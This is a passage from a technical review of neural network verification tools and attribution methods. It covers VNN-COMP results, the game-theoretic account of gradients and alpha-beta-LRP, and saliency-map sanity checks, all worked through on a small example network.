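If a neuron might be active or inactive within the box, the formulas have to approximate it. For a lower bound, the verifier may replace max(0, z) by az for any a between 0 and 1. In a network with one hidden layer, this amounts to a randomised policy in which Max continues at that neuron with probability a. Neurons where Min moves need an upper bound on max(0, z) instead. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the values of a by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. In deeper networks, the approximation matches a policy less closely, because the verifier adds up a neuron's positive and negative contributions before choosing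 the approximation, while the game keeps them in separate states.

Verification researchers measure progress in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample, and a wrong answer lost 15 times as many points as a right answer earned. The networks ranged from synthetic test cases with as few as 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

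α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent. It had also won the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and its team had won four times in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

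Two weaker entries give some idea of how much the choice of method matters. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation without branching, proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Agate, which proved 254, relies on interval bounds and divides the input box, so it is the entry closest to what Proposition 6 offers. Agate was an early version that did not enter every benchmark, so the method accounts for only part of the gap, but the three tools rank in the order the theory suggests.

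Even a tool that scores highly in the competition can leave many problems undecided. One benchmark uses six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided, with 1,000 seconds for each. It did worst on a network that classified 85 per cent of the test images correctly. For that network, it certified a correct answer under small changes for only 60 per cent of the images and ran out of time on 14 per cent.

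Gaubert and Vlassopoulos report no experiments, so there is no direct evidence on how their certificates would compare with these tools. They mention policy iteration, which might make a search over policies practical. It starts with one policy and repeatedly improves it, which often avoids trying most of the alternatives, and other researchers have already used it to verify computer programs. Anyone building a verifier this way would have to show that a few policies can cover the boxes that matter in practice.

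### Sufficient reasons

Verification can also produce explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, however the other features vary within a given distance. The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. To find one, a program can start with all the features and try removing them one at a time, using a verifier to check each time whether the remaining set is still sufficient. The result may depend on the order in which the program tries the features.

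In the small network, suppose that a feature outside the explanation may change by up to 3. If x1 stays at 10 and x2 varies from 2 to 8, the output is 116 − 6x2, which is at least 68, so the network still accepts and x1 alone is sufficient. If x2 stays at 5 and x1 varies from 7 to 13, the output falls as low as 29, so x2 alone is not sufficient. The explanation "x1 = 10" is therefore minimal. Unlike an attribution score, it comes with a guarantee about other inputs and doesn't rank the features by how much they contributed.

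The quality of such explanations depends on the verifier. With x1 fixed and x2 between 2 and 8, the interval bound gives a lower limit of

7 + 2 · (42 + 70 − 64) + 5 · (10 + 4 − 33) = 8.

A program that relied on this bound could not remove x2 and would report both features, which is a sufficient explanation but larger than necessary. *FAME* (2026) accepts explanations that may not be minimal in exchange for speed. It computes them by abstract interpretation and provides a way to measure how far they might be from minimal. On medium and large networks, it produced smaller explanations in less time than an earlier method, VERIX+. It also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods become intractable.

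A policy could serve as the verifier's proof in such a search. The policy "always continue" certifies the explanation "x1 = 10" with two evaluations, at (10, 2) and (10, 8), where the outputs are 104 and 68. Since f^π is concave, it cannot fall below 68 between them. With k features left free, the same check needs 2^k evaluations, so it would suit explanations that leave out only a few features, but the short explanations people usually want leave out many.

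## Attribution methods as equilibria of a game

An attribution method scores features, whereas a sufficient reason only lists them. Many attribution methods make a single pass from the output back to the inputs, the same direction as play in the ReLU net game. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and three co-authors proved that two of the best-known backward methods, the gradient and αβ-LRP, follow from optimal play in two variants of the game.

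### Scores from a backward pass

The simplest backward score is the gradient, which the chain rule computes from the output back to the inputs. It doesn't divide the output among the inputs. At both (10, 5) and (20, 5), the gradient is 19 for x1 and −6 for x2, although the output is 86 at the first point and 276 at the second.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected to gradients on these grounds, since a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. They wanted scores that add up to the output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation or LRP, first gives the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the output. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons or inputs that feed it, according to their contributions. The contribution of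 neuron i to neuron j is aᵢwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is the output of neuron i (or the value of input i) and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j. A neuron's bias keeps its own share.

In the small network, the output neuron's pre-activation of 86 is the sum of 7 from the bias, 144 from hidden neuron 1 and −65 from hidden neuron 2, so these numbers are also their relevances. Hidden neuron 1 divides its 144 among its bias, x1 and x2 in the proportions 42 : 70 : −40. Hidden neuron 2 divides its −65 in the proportions 33 : −10 : −10. In total, x1 receives 190, x2 receives −30 and the biases keep −74, the same totals as in the path sum. Each input's score is therefore its gradient times its value. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* notes that the basic rule always reduces to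 gradient times input, which explains deep networks poorly because their gradients are often noisy.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write u⁺ for max(0, u) and u⁻ for max(0, −u). Let Pⱼ be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j and Nⱼ the sum of the sizes of the negative ones, with the bias included on whichever side it belongs. Then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / (Pⱼ + ε) − β (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / (Nⱼ + ε) ] Rⱼ.

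The constants α and β satisfy α − β = 1, and a common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. The stabiliser ε is a small number that keeps the denominators away from 0. Any term with a denominator of 0 counts as 0.

Requiring the scores to add up to the output is too weak a condition to settle which rule to use. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that such a rule could give every pixel of an image the same score, or give the whole output to the first pixel. They describe the choice of LRP rules up to then as mainly heuristic. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, an earlier attempt at unification expressed several methods as modified gradients but left out the αβ rule. The games are meant to account for both those methods and the αβ rule.

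### The Stopping Game

The ReLU net game keeps a single running total, which rises when Max collects a payment and falls when Min does. The Stopping Game has the same states, probabilities and discount factors, but it gives each player a separate account that never receives a negative amount. When a player continues at a neuron, a positive bias goes to that player's account, and the absolute value of a negative bias goes to the opponent's. The same rule applies to the inputs at the end of the game.

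Each player still wants to lead the opponent by as much as possible. A player who cared only about their own account would never gain by stopping. At (30, 5), for example, Min stops at hidden neuron 2 only because continuing would add more to Max's account than to Min's. The optimal choices are therefore the same as in the ReLU net game, and Max's final lead equals the network's output.

We find the two accounts by giving each neuron two numbers, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. A positive weight passes on the two numbers in the same order, and a negative weight swaps them because the turn passes to the other player. If the player stops, both numbers become 0. Zimmermann and colleagues call this the Stopping Decomposition. At (10, 5) it gives the following amounts.

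| Neuron | Player to move | Opponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 42 + 70 = 112 | 40 | 72 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 33 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 13 |
| Output neuron | 7 + 2 · 112 + 5 · 20 = 331 | 2 · 40 + 5 · 33 = 245 | 86 |

The output of 86 is thus 331 for Max minus 245 for Min. Of the seven path terms at this input, the five positive ones add up to 331 and the two negative ones to −245. The same holds in any network, so the decomposition separates the positive and negative parts of the path sum without listing the paths. A network in which Max collects 86 and Min collects nothing would also output 86, and the ReLU net game would give it the same value.

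The two accounts can jump where the output does not, so a tiny change in the input can greatly change the balance between support and opposition. On the line x2 = 5, hidden neuron 2 switches off at x1 = 23. Just before that point, Max's account is close to 578 and Min's is 245. Just after, they are close to 413 and 80. Both fall by 165 because the trajectories through hidden neuron 2 no longer continue, so the output, which is the difference between the accounts, stays near 333.

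A related decomposition writes the network as a difference of two convex functions and avoids these jumps. In it, an inactive neuron passes on two equal amounts instead of two zeros, so routes that don't affect the output still add to both terms of the difference. At (30, 5) it gives 711 − 280 = 431, whereas the Stopping Decomposition gives 511 − 80 = 431.

### The gradient as a difference of occupation measures

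The occupation measure of a state is the expected discounted weight of the trajectories that pass through it. It is the number that the backward pass over paths produces when it tracks the two players' turns separately. The first theorem about the Stopping Game states that the gradient is the occupation measure at the Max state minus the one at the Min state. At (10, 5), this gives:

x1: 19 − 0 = 19
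x2: 10 − 16 = −6.

The proof follows the chain rule. Choose an input, and let Dⱼ be the difference between the occupation measures of its Max and Min states when play starts at neuron j with Max to move. If Max stops at neuron j, Dⱼ is 0. If Max continues, neuron i counts with a weight of |wᵢⱼ|, as in the ReLU net game, and there are again two cases:

- If wᵢⱼ is positive, Max still has the turn, and the contribution is |wᵢⱼ| Dᵢ.
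- If wᵢⱼ is negative, Min has the turn. This swaps the Max and Min states in everything that follows, so the contribution is −|wᵢⱼ| Dᵢ.

Both equal wᵢⱼDᵢ, so Dⱼ is Σ wᵢⱼDᵢ at an active neuron and 0 at an inactive one. The chain rule passes derivatives through a ReLU network in the same way. At the chosen input, D is 1, as is the derivative of an input with respect to itself. The two calculations start with the same number and follow the same rule, so they agree at every neuron. If a pre-activation is exactly 0, the derivative may not exist, and the theorem then uses the value that results if the players stop at ties.

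The separate occupation measures are derivatives too. Near (10, 5), Max's account is 91 + 19x1 + 10x2 and Min's is 165 + 16x2, so raising x2 by 1 adds 10 to Max's account and 16 to Min's. The gradient of −6 is only the difference between these, and it would also be −6 if Max gained nothing and Min gained 6.

### The Routing Game

In the Stopping Game, the probability of moving to a neuron depends only on the weights. LRP also uses the activations, so an inactive neuron receives no relevance, however large its weight. The Routing Game makes room for this by letting the players choose where play goes next. A turn at a neuron has three steps:

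1. The player to move stops or continues.
2. If the player continues, a fair coin decides which contributions to the neuron play will follow. For the positive ones, the same player keeps the turn. For the negative ones, the turn passes to the opponent. A discount factor of 2 makes up for the coin when the players work out their values.
3. The player who now has the turn chooses among the contributions of that sign and moves to the corresponding neuron or input. The bias is also an option if it has that sign, and choosing it ends the game.

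Moving along a weight wᵢ gives a payoff of log |wᵢ|, and the next state has value log aᵢ, where aᵢ is its neuron's activation. The option's total value is therefore log cᵢ, where cᵢ = aᵢ|wᵢ| is the size of the contribution.

If this were all, the player would always choose the largest contribution. But players may randomise, and the game also rewards them for spreading their choices. If option i has probability πᵢ, the player maximises

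Σ πᵢ log cᵢ + τ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ.

H is the entropy of the choice, which is 0 if the player always picks the same option and largest if all options are equally likely. The temperature τ sets the size of the reward.

To find the best policy, let C = Σ cᵢ^(1/τ) and qᵢ = cᵢ^(1/τ) / C. Substituting log cᵢ = τ log qᵢ + τ log C turns the player's objective into

τ log C − τ Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ/qᵢ).

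The last sum is the relative entropy between π and q, which is never negative and is 0 only if π = q. The best policy is therefore q, and it is worth τ log C. At τ = 1, this means

qᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cₖ, with value log Σ cₖ.

The player therefore chooses each option in proportion to its contribution, which is its activation times its weight. Not always choosing the largest contribution lowers the expected payoff, but the entropy reward more than makes up for this, and the value is the logarithm of the sum of the contributions.

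Suppose the input is (10, 5) and the coin selects the positive contributions to the output neuron. Max can choose hidden neuron 1, which contributes 144, or the bias, which contributes 7. Always choosing hidden neuron 1 is worth log 144 ≈ 4.97. Choosing it with probability 144/151 ≈ 0.95 and the bias otherwise is worth log 151 ≈ 5.02, including the reward for entropy. The negative contributions are worth log 65 to Min. Before the coin toss, Max compares 151 with 65 and continues because the difference, 86, is positive. The value at the output neuron is log 86, so this game also reproduces the network's forward pass.

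Nothing in the network requires logarithmic payoffs or an entropy reward with τ = 1. Zimmermann and colleagues say they chose their games to recover existing attribution rules. The theorem shows what payoffs a player would need in order to divide play as LRP divides relevance, but it does not show that anything in the network justifies those payoffs.

### From routing to αβ-LRP

Finally, we count the trajectories, multiplying a trajectory's weight by 2α each time play follows positive contributions and by 2β each time it follows negative ones. Because the coin gives each branch a probability of ½, an option reached through positive contributions receives α times its share, and one reached through negative contributions receives β times its share. The negative branch also passes the turn, which reverses the sign when we subtract the Min state's occupation measure from the Max state's. The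 difference then obeys the αβ rule at every neuron, and multiplying it by the network's output gives the αβ-LRP score.

With α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0, the relevance at (10, 5) moves as follows.

| Neuron and its relevance | Passed to positive contributions | Passed to negative contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Output neuron, 86 | bias 8, hidden neuron 1 164 | hidden neuron 2 −86 |
| Hidden neuron 1, 164 | bias 123, x1 205 | x2 −164 |
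| Hidden neuron 2, −86 | bias −172 | x1 43, x2 43 |

The αβ-LRP totals are about 248 for x1, −121 for x2 and −41 for the biases, which add up to 86. Gradient times input gives 190, −30 and −74. Both methods give x1 a positive score and x2 a negative one, but the score for x2 is about four times as large under αβ-LRP.

Part of the gap comes from how αβ-LRP treats negative contributions. Hidden neuron 2 contributes −65 to the output neuron, but the rule assigns it a relevance of −86, because all the negative contributions to a neuron together receive −β times that neuron's relevance, however small they are. At (22.9, 5), hidden neuron 2 has an activation of 0.1 and lowers the output by 0.5, to 331.1. With ε = 0, it still receives a relevance of −331.1. When it switches off at x1 = 23, its relevance drops to 0.

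The scores also do not add up to the output if a neuron has contributions of only one sign. At (30, 5), the output neuron has no negative contributions, so the rule passes on 2 · 431 = 862 and subtracts nothing. The condition α − β = 1 therefore preserves the total only if every neuron with nonzero relevance has contributions of both signs.

The constants α and β affect the count but not the players' payoffs, so the optimal policies and the probability of each trajectory are the same for every α and β. All members of the αβ family therefore share one equilibrium and differ only in how much weight they give to support and opposition.

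### Routing and the rescaling of neurons

Rescaling a hidden neuron changes the transition probabilities in the Stopping Game, as in the ReLU net game, but not in the Routing Game if ε = 0. Rescaling multiplies the neuron's activation by the same factor that divides its outgoing weights, so its contributions to later neurons don't change. The contributions it receives are all multiplied by that factor, so their proportions don't change either.

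Suppose we double the weights and bias of hidden neuron 1 and halve its outgoing weight. Its positive contributions become 84 from the bias and 140 from x1, so its player still chooses x1 with probability 140/224 = 0.625. Hidden neuron 1 still contributes 1 · 144 = 144 to the output neuron, so every routing probability is unchanged. This holds at any temperature τ, because the common factor still cancels when all the contributions are raised to the power 1/τ.

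The stabiliser removes this advantage, because ε stays fixed while the contributions change. With ε = 0.5, the default in *Playing the Network Backward*, the scores at (10, 5) are about 245 for x1 and −120 for x2. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of hidden neuron 1 by 0.01 and its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the scores become 183 and −31. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive quite different explanations unless one first fixes the scale of the neurons or sets ε to 0. A stabiliser proportional to the size of the contributions would also avoid the problem, but it would no longer weaken the scores of neurons with small activations.

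### The adjustable settings

Zimmermann and colleagues derive new attribution methods by changing parts of the game. The table lists the main settings for ReLU networks.

| Setting | Change in the Routing Game | Result is still exactly αβ-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | weights for following positive and negative contributions | yes |
| Stabiliser ε | an extra option that ends play, with payoff log ε | yes |
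| Temperature τ | size of the reward for spreading choices | only if τ = 1 |
| Risk aversion λ | caution about neurons that are sensitive to noise | only if λ = 0 |
| Gate smoothing | a chance of continuing, in place of a fixed choice | only if switched off |

The stabiliser ε corresponds to an outside option in the game. A player whose contributions add up to P takes this option with probability ε/(P + ε), and the relevance sent there never reaches an input. At (10, 5), hidden neuron 2's share of the output neuron's negative relevance falls only slightly, from 1 to 65/65.5. At (22.9, 5), the neuron's contribution is 0.5, the same as ε, so its relevance is halved to about −166. As the neuron switches off, its relevance now shrinks gradually to 0 instead of jumping there. The correspondence is exact for the form of the rule that adds ε to both denominators, as common software does. Bach and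 colleagues presented the stabiliser and the αβ rule as separate alternatives.

The lower the temperature τ, the more play concentrates on the largest contributions. At hidden neuron 1, the player who follows positive contributions chooses between x1, which contributes 70, and the bias, which contributes 42. The probability of choosing x1 is 74 per cent at τ = 0.5, 63 per cent at τ = 1 and 56 per cent at τ = 2. With α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the score of x1 from 248 to 295.

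For this setting, the players apply the new temperature only to their immediate choice and take the values of later states from the game at τ = 1. Using τ = 0.5 throughout would make the positive contributions to hidden neuron 1 worth √(70² + 42²) ≈ 82 instead of 112. Its activation in the game would then be about 42 instead of 72, so the game would describe a different network. The shortcut keeps the original activations, but each player chooses at one temperature and predicts later play at another. The resulting policies are not an equilibrium at either temperature, although an equilibrium exists for every τ above 0.

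Risk aversion changes the decision to stop. In the earlier example with noisy inputs, the cautious estimate of the pre-activation, μ + λσ (its mean plus λ standard deviations), is below 0 at hidden neuron 2, so the player stops there even though the neuron is active. If play has to continue at the output neuron, the Stopping Game gives scores of 14 and −16 instead of 19 and −6. These scores are the gradient in the neighbouring linear region, where hidden neuron 2 is inactive. Rescaling a neuron multiplies μ and σ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the decision.

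Gate smoothing replaces that decision with a probability of continuing, Φ(μ/σ + λ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is as if the player observed the gain from continuing only through random noise. In the same example, the player at hidden neuron 2 continues with probability 0.48. Smoothing departs from the exact rule on a ReLU network, but it can be exact for other networks. If the players in the Stopping Game receive an entropy reward for randomising between stopping and continuing, the difference in occupation measures is exactly the gradient of the corresponding softplus network.

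Some networks also require choices that the theorems don't determine. A skip connection adds a neuron's signal to one from an earlier layer, and in both games a coin flip determines which of the two signals play follows. In the Stopping Game, any other probabilities would give the same gradient if the discounts matched. In the Routing Game, the probabilities determine how much relevance each signal receives. A fair coin gives equal relevance to a signal of 99 and a signal of 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues describe this even split as a convention. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have attention layers, which combine signals from different parts of the input using weights that themselves depend on the input. Zimmermann and colleagues hold these attention weights fixed and apply the αβ rule to the rest.

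### Two earlier justifications

Excitation Backprop predates the Routing Game by a decade and resembles it, but has no opponent. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes a random walk from the output of an image classifier towards its input. At each neuron, the walk moves only along connections with non-negative weights, with a probability proportional to activation times weight. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk visits it. The walk is a Markov chain that eventually stops, and one can regard it as a game with a single player whose policy is fixed.

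In the small network, the only positive weight into the output neuron comes from hidden neuron 1, and the only positive weight into hidden neuron 1 comes from x1. The walk therefore always ends at x1, which receives a score of 1, while x2 receives 0. The walk never visits hidden neuron 2, although switching that neuron off would raise the output from 86 to 151. The Routing Game includes hidden neuron 2 by passing the turn to Min, which gives x2 a nonzero score.

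The original paper also included opposition by constructing a second output neuron with the signs of all its weights reversed, computing a second set of scores from it, and subtracting them from the first. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the ordinary scores for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, and the subtraction removed much of that highlighting. This method reverses signs only at the output, whereas in the Routing Game the turn can change at every neuron. With the subtraction, hidden neuron 2 in the small network receives −1, but both of its weights are negative, so the walk ends there and x2 still receives 0.

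*Playing the Network Backward* identifies Excitation Backprop with αβ-LRP for α = 1 and β = 0. The two match exactly only if positive biases receive no relevance. Excitation Backprop divides all the relevance among the neurons, so it would give the full 86 to x1, while the αβ rule as stated above would give 51 to x1 and 35 to the biases.

Deep Taylor decomposition gives the same special case, using calculus. Montavon and colleagues ask how a neuron's inputs would have to change to bring its output to 0, and credit each input with its share of the drop. When the inputs are never negative, they reduce those with positive weights by the same proportion and leave the others unchanged. Each input's share is then proportional to its positive contribution. At the output neuron of the small network, lowering y1 from 72 to 29 reduces 7 + 2y1 − 65 from 86 to 0, so hidden neuron 1 receives all 86.

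This argument requires a point where the neuron's output is 0, and Montavon and colleagues guarantee one by requiring every bias to be zero or negative. Hidden neuron 1 has a bias of 42. Lowering x1 from 10 to 0 leaves its pre-activation at 42 − 40 = 2, so its output never reaches 0 along that line and the derivation fails. The method also rules out negative scores, which amounts to assuming that no part of the input counts against the prediction. That assumption is false at (10, 5), where raising x2 lowers the output.

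The Routing Game needs neither condition. Zimmermann and colleagues say that Deep Taylor decomposition left the general αβ rule as an open problem and that their game solves it. The game does give a model in which the general rule holds exactly, even with positive biases and negative scores. But Deep Taylor decomposition derived its values of α and β from a question about the neuron, whereas the Routing Game works with any α and β, using them to weight trajectories that the players have already chosen. Choosing between α = 1, β = 0 and α = 2, β = 1 therefore requires evidence from outside the game.

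## What the attribution experiments found

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such evidence in experiments on three image classifiers. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines them through attention. All three had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For an image classifier, an attribution method gives every pixel a score, and the scores form a heatmap. One group of experiments tested whether the results depend on what the network has learned, and another compared the heatmaps with those of other methods.

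### Comparing calculations instead of heatmaps

If a heatmap explains a network, it should change when the network's weights change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and comparing the heatmaps before and after. The cascading version of the test randomizes the layers one after another, starting at the output. A heatmap that hardly changes must reflect something other than what the network learned, such as the edges in the image.

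A heatmap is only a summary of the trajectories in a game, and different trajectories can produce the same summary. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also compare the trajectories themselves. Let P(ζ) and Q(ζ) be the probabilities of a trajectory ζ in two games. Their overlap, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and the Hellinger distance H are

BC = Σ √(P(ζ) Q(ζ)) and H = √(1 − BC).

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no trajectory is possible in both games.

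A large network has too many trajectories to list, but one backward pass computes the exact sum over them. The pass starts with an overlap of 1 at the output neuron. For each possible move, it multiplies the overlap at the current state by √(pq), where p and q are the probabilities of that move in the two games, and adds the result to the overlap at the next state. The total at the end of play is BC. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of connections.

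In the small network's Stopping Game, play at both (10, 5) and (30, 5) moves to hidden neuron 1 with probability 2/7 and to hidden neuron 2 with probability 5/7, so these are the overlaps between the two games at those neurons. From hidden neuron 1 the games continue identically, and the overlap stays at 2/7. At hidden neuron 2, Min continues in one game and stops in the other, so the overlap drops to 0. The total overlap is therefore BC = 2/7, and the distance is H = √(5/7) ≈ 0.85, which is close to its maximum of 1 even though only one neuron has switched.

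The same pass divides H² among the places where play can end. Here, half goes to the cemetery, a third to x2 and a sixth to x1. In an image classifier, these shares map the pixels where two calculations differ.

The distance H depends only on the probabilities, not the discount factors. If we double the output neuron's weights and bias, the output at (10, 5) rises from 86 to 172, but H stays at 0. H can also be large when nothing important has changed. Rescaling a neuron alters the Stopping Game's probabilities, and renumbering neurons has an even greater effect. If we swap the order of the two hidden neurons, the network computes the same function and every input keeps its score. But Max now moves at the second neuron in the list and Min at the first, so the two games have no trajectory in common and H is 1. A large distance between two networks with similar heatmaps therefore doesn't prove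 that there is a real difference that the heatmaps don't show.

### What happened when the layers became random

In the cascading test, the distance jumped as soon as one layer was randomised and then levelled off. The rules of the game make such a jump likely, because a random weight has the same sign as the learned one only about half the time, and when the signs differ, the next turn goes to the other player. Randomising the output layer therefore leaves an overlap of at most about one half, which means a distance of at least 0.7.

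To find out where the distance should level off, Zimmermann and colleagues compared pairs of independently randomised networks in 500 rounds. The average distance was between 0.94 and 0.97, except for the Routing Game on VGG-16, where it was 1.00. The other averages were below 1 because the two games being compared sometimes stop early at the same inactive neuron. Among trajectories that reach the input, the distance is 1.00 for both types of game on all three networks.

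The heatmaps behaved differently. The table gives the rank correlation between the heatmaps of the trained and the randomised network, averaged over 565 test images. This correlation measures how similarly the two heatmaps rank the pixels by importance, ignoring the signs of the scores. LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a stabiliser. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients at points between a black image and the actual one.

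| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Routing Game, unmodified | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localisation | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

On ViT-B/16, the unmodified Routing Game (αβ-LRP with α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.5) has a correlation of 0.454, meaning it kept more of its pixel ranking than any other method in the comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this as a failure of the heatmap. They argue from the Hellinger distance that the calculation itself has changed completely, and that the failure arises because this change disappears when the trajectories are added up into pixel scores. They add that this explanation does not make the heatmap suitable for debugging a model.

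They then checked whether the two measures single out the same images. With only part of each network randomised, they ranked the 565 images by Hellinger distance and by heatmap similarity, and the correlation between the rankings never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. Noise in the distances is unlikely to explain this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, where the distances from the two games, counting only surviving trajectories, ranked the images similarly (0.85 and 0.89). On ViT-B/16 they agreed much less (0.28). The heatmap similarity scores for the gradient and the Routing Game also correlated weakly, at between −0.10 and 0.30, so the choice of attribution method changes which images look suspicious.

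### What a distance near its maximum can distinguish

A measure that plateaus almost immediately can be used to distinguish a trained network from a damaged one, but not to determine how much damage there is. Accuracy on test images would also reveal a randomised layer. Two separately trained networks that work equally well might also be almost as far apart as two random ones, because neurons have no standard order. *Playing the Network Backward* does not report a comparison between separately trained networks.

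The distance is more informative when only the input changes and the network stays the same, because the neurons then stay in the same positions. Zimmermann and colleagues added random noise to images, and the average distance from the clean image grew with the amount of noise in both games and on all three networks. They also compared pairs of images from the same class with pairs from different classes.

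| Network | Stopping Game, same class | Stopping Game, different classes | Routing Game, same class | Routing Game, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

At least one game separates the two kinds of pair on each network, but not always the same one. The Routing Game works on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but stays at 1.00 on VGG-16, where only the Stopping Game works. Counting only surviving trajectories removes the signal, because nearly all those distances are close to 1.

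These results show that trajectories carry some information about an image's content, but not that a game is needed to obtain it. For a fixed ReLU network, the Stopping Game's probabilities depend on the input only through the activation pattern, so its distance is a weighted count of the neurons that switched. An unweighted count, or a comparison of the activations in a late layer, might separate the classes as well or better, but the paper doesn't include either as a baseline.

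### The dispute about randomisation tests

Researchers broadly agree that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they disagree about what a similarity score proves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls checks for this dependence necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) began with conflicting results from two tests of attribution methods. LRP and guided backpropagation (a modified form of the gradient) did worse than the plain gradient on a test that randomizes the network's layers, but much better on one that blurs the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the prediction falls.

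One reason they give is that noise passes the test easily, because two heatmaps of pure noise have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why the gradient scores so well in the table of rank correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise warn that the gradient's sensitivity to the weights doesn't make it faithful.

The other reason is that randomising from the output leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed the same neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group then has about a 3 per cent chance of making the larger positive contribution. A good explanation should therefore keep highlighting the same regions for a while as the layers are randomised. Skip connections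 add to the effect. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed correlated with the old ones and the LRP heatmap barely changed. They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation depends on the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

This second argument does not explain the 0.454 on ViT-B/16, because the early layers were also random by then. However, the re-initialisation left some learned parts unchanged: the normalisation layers, the position and class embeddings, and the projections that determine which patches attend to which. Some of the surviving structure may come from these parts, although the other methods ran on the same partly trained network and preserved less structure.

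The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's heatmaps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the rank correlation between their patches was negative and their top tenths overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out the opposite problem in the original experiments, where some measures registered a change between heatmaps that looked very similar.

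A reference level makes the scores easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, compares trained models with randomised ones and randomised models with each other. The trained model's heatmaps were always less similar to the random models' heatmaps than those were to one another. Zimmermann and colleagues provide such a reference for the Hellinger distance but not for the heatmaps. If the Routing Game's heatmaps for two random transformers also correlated at about 0.45, the shared structure would probably come from the image and the architecture.

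A method can also fail for numerical reasons. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) explain VGG-16 by splitting it into a difference of two convex functions. The explanations from one of their methods hardly changed when they randomised the last three layers. They attribute this to values that grow explosively during the backward pass and mask the effect of the randomisation.

### How the case study measured heatmaps

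The other experiments measure heatmap quality on trained networks. Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a dataset in which every image has a mask marking the object's pixels. They tried 2,021 configurations of the methods on 50 validation images. For each method they picked one configuration for localisation and another for faithfulness, and ran both once on the 565 test images.

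- **Localisation** is agreement with the mask. The main measure is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the object.
- **Faithfulness** is agreement with the network's behaviour. Pixel flipping replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and records the average score of the class while the first 20 per cent of the pixels disappear. A low number is good, because it means that the heatmap found pixels the network relied on.
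- **Robustness** is stability under noise. The program adds 50 different samples of noise to an image and records the largest relative change in the heatmap. Lower is better here too.

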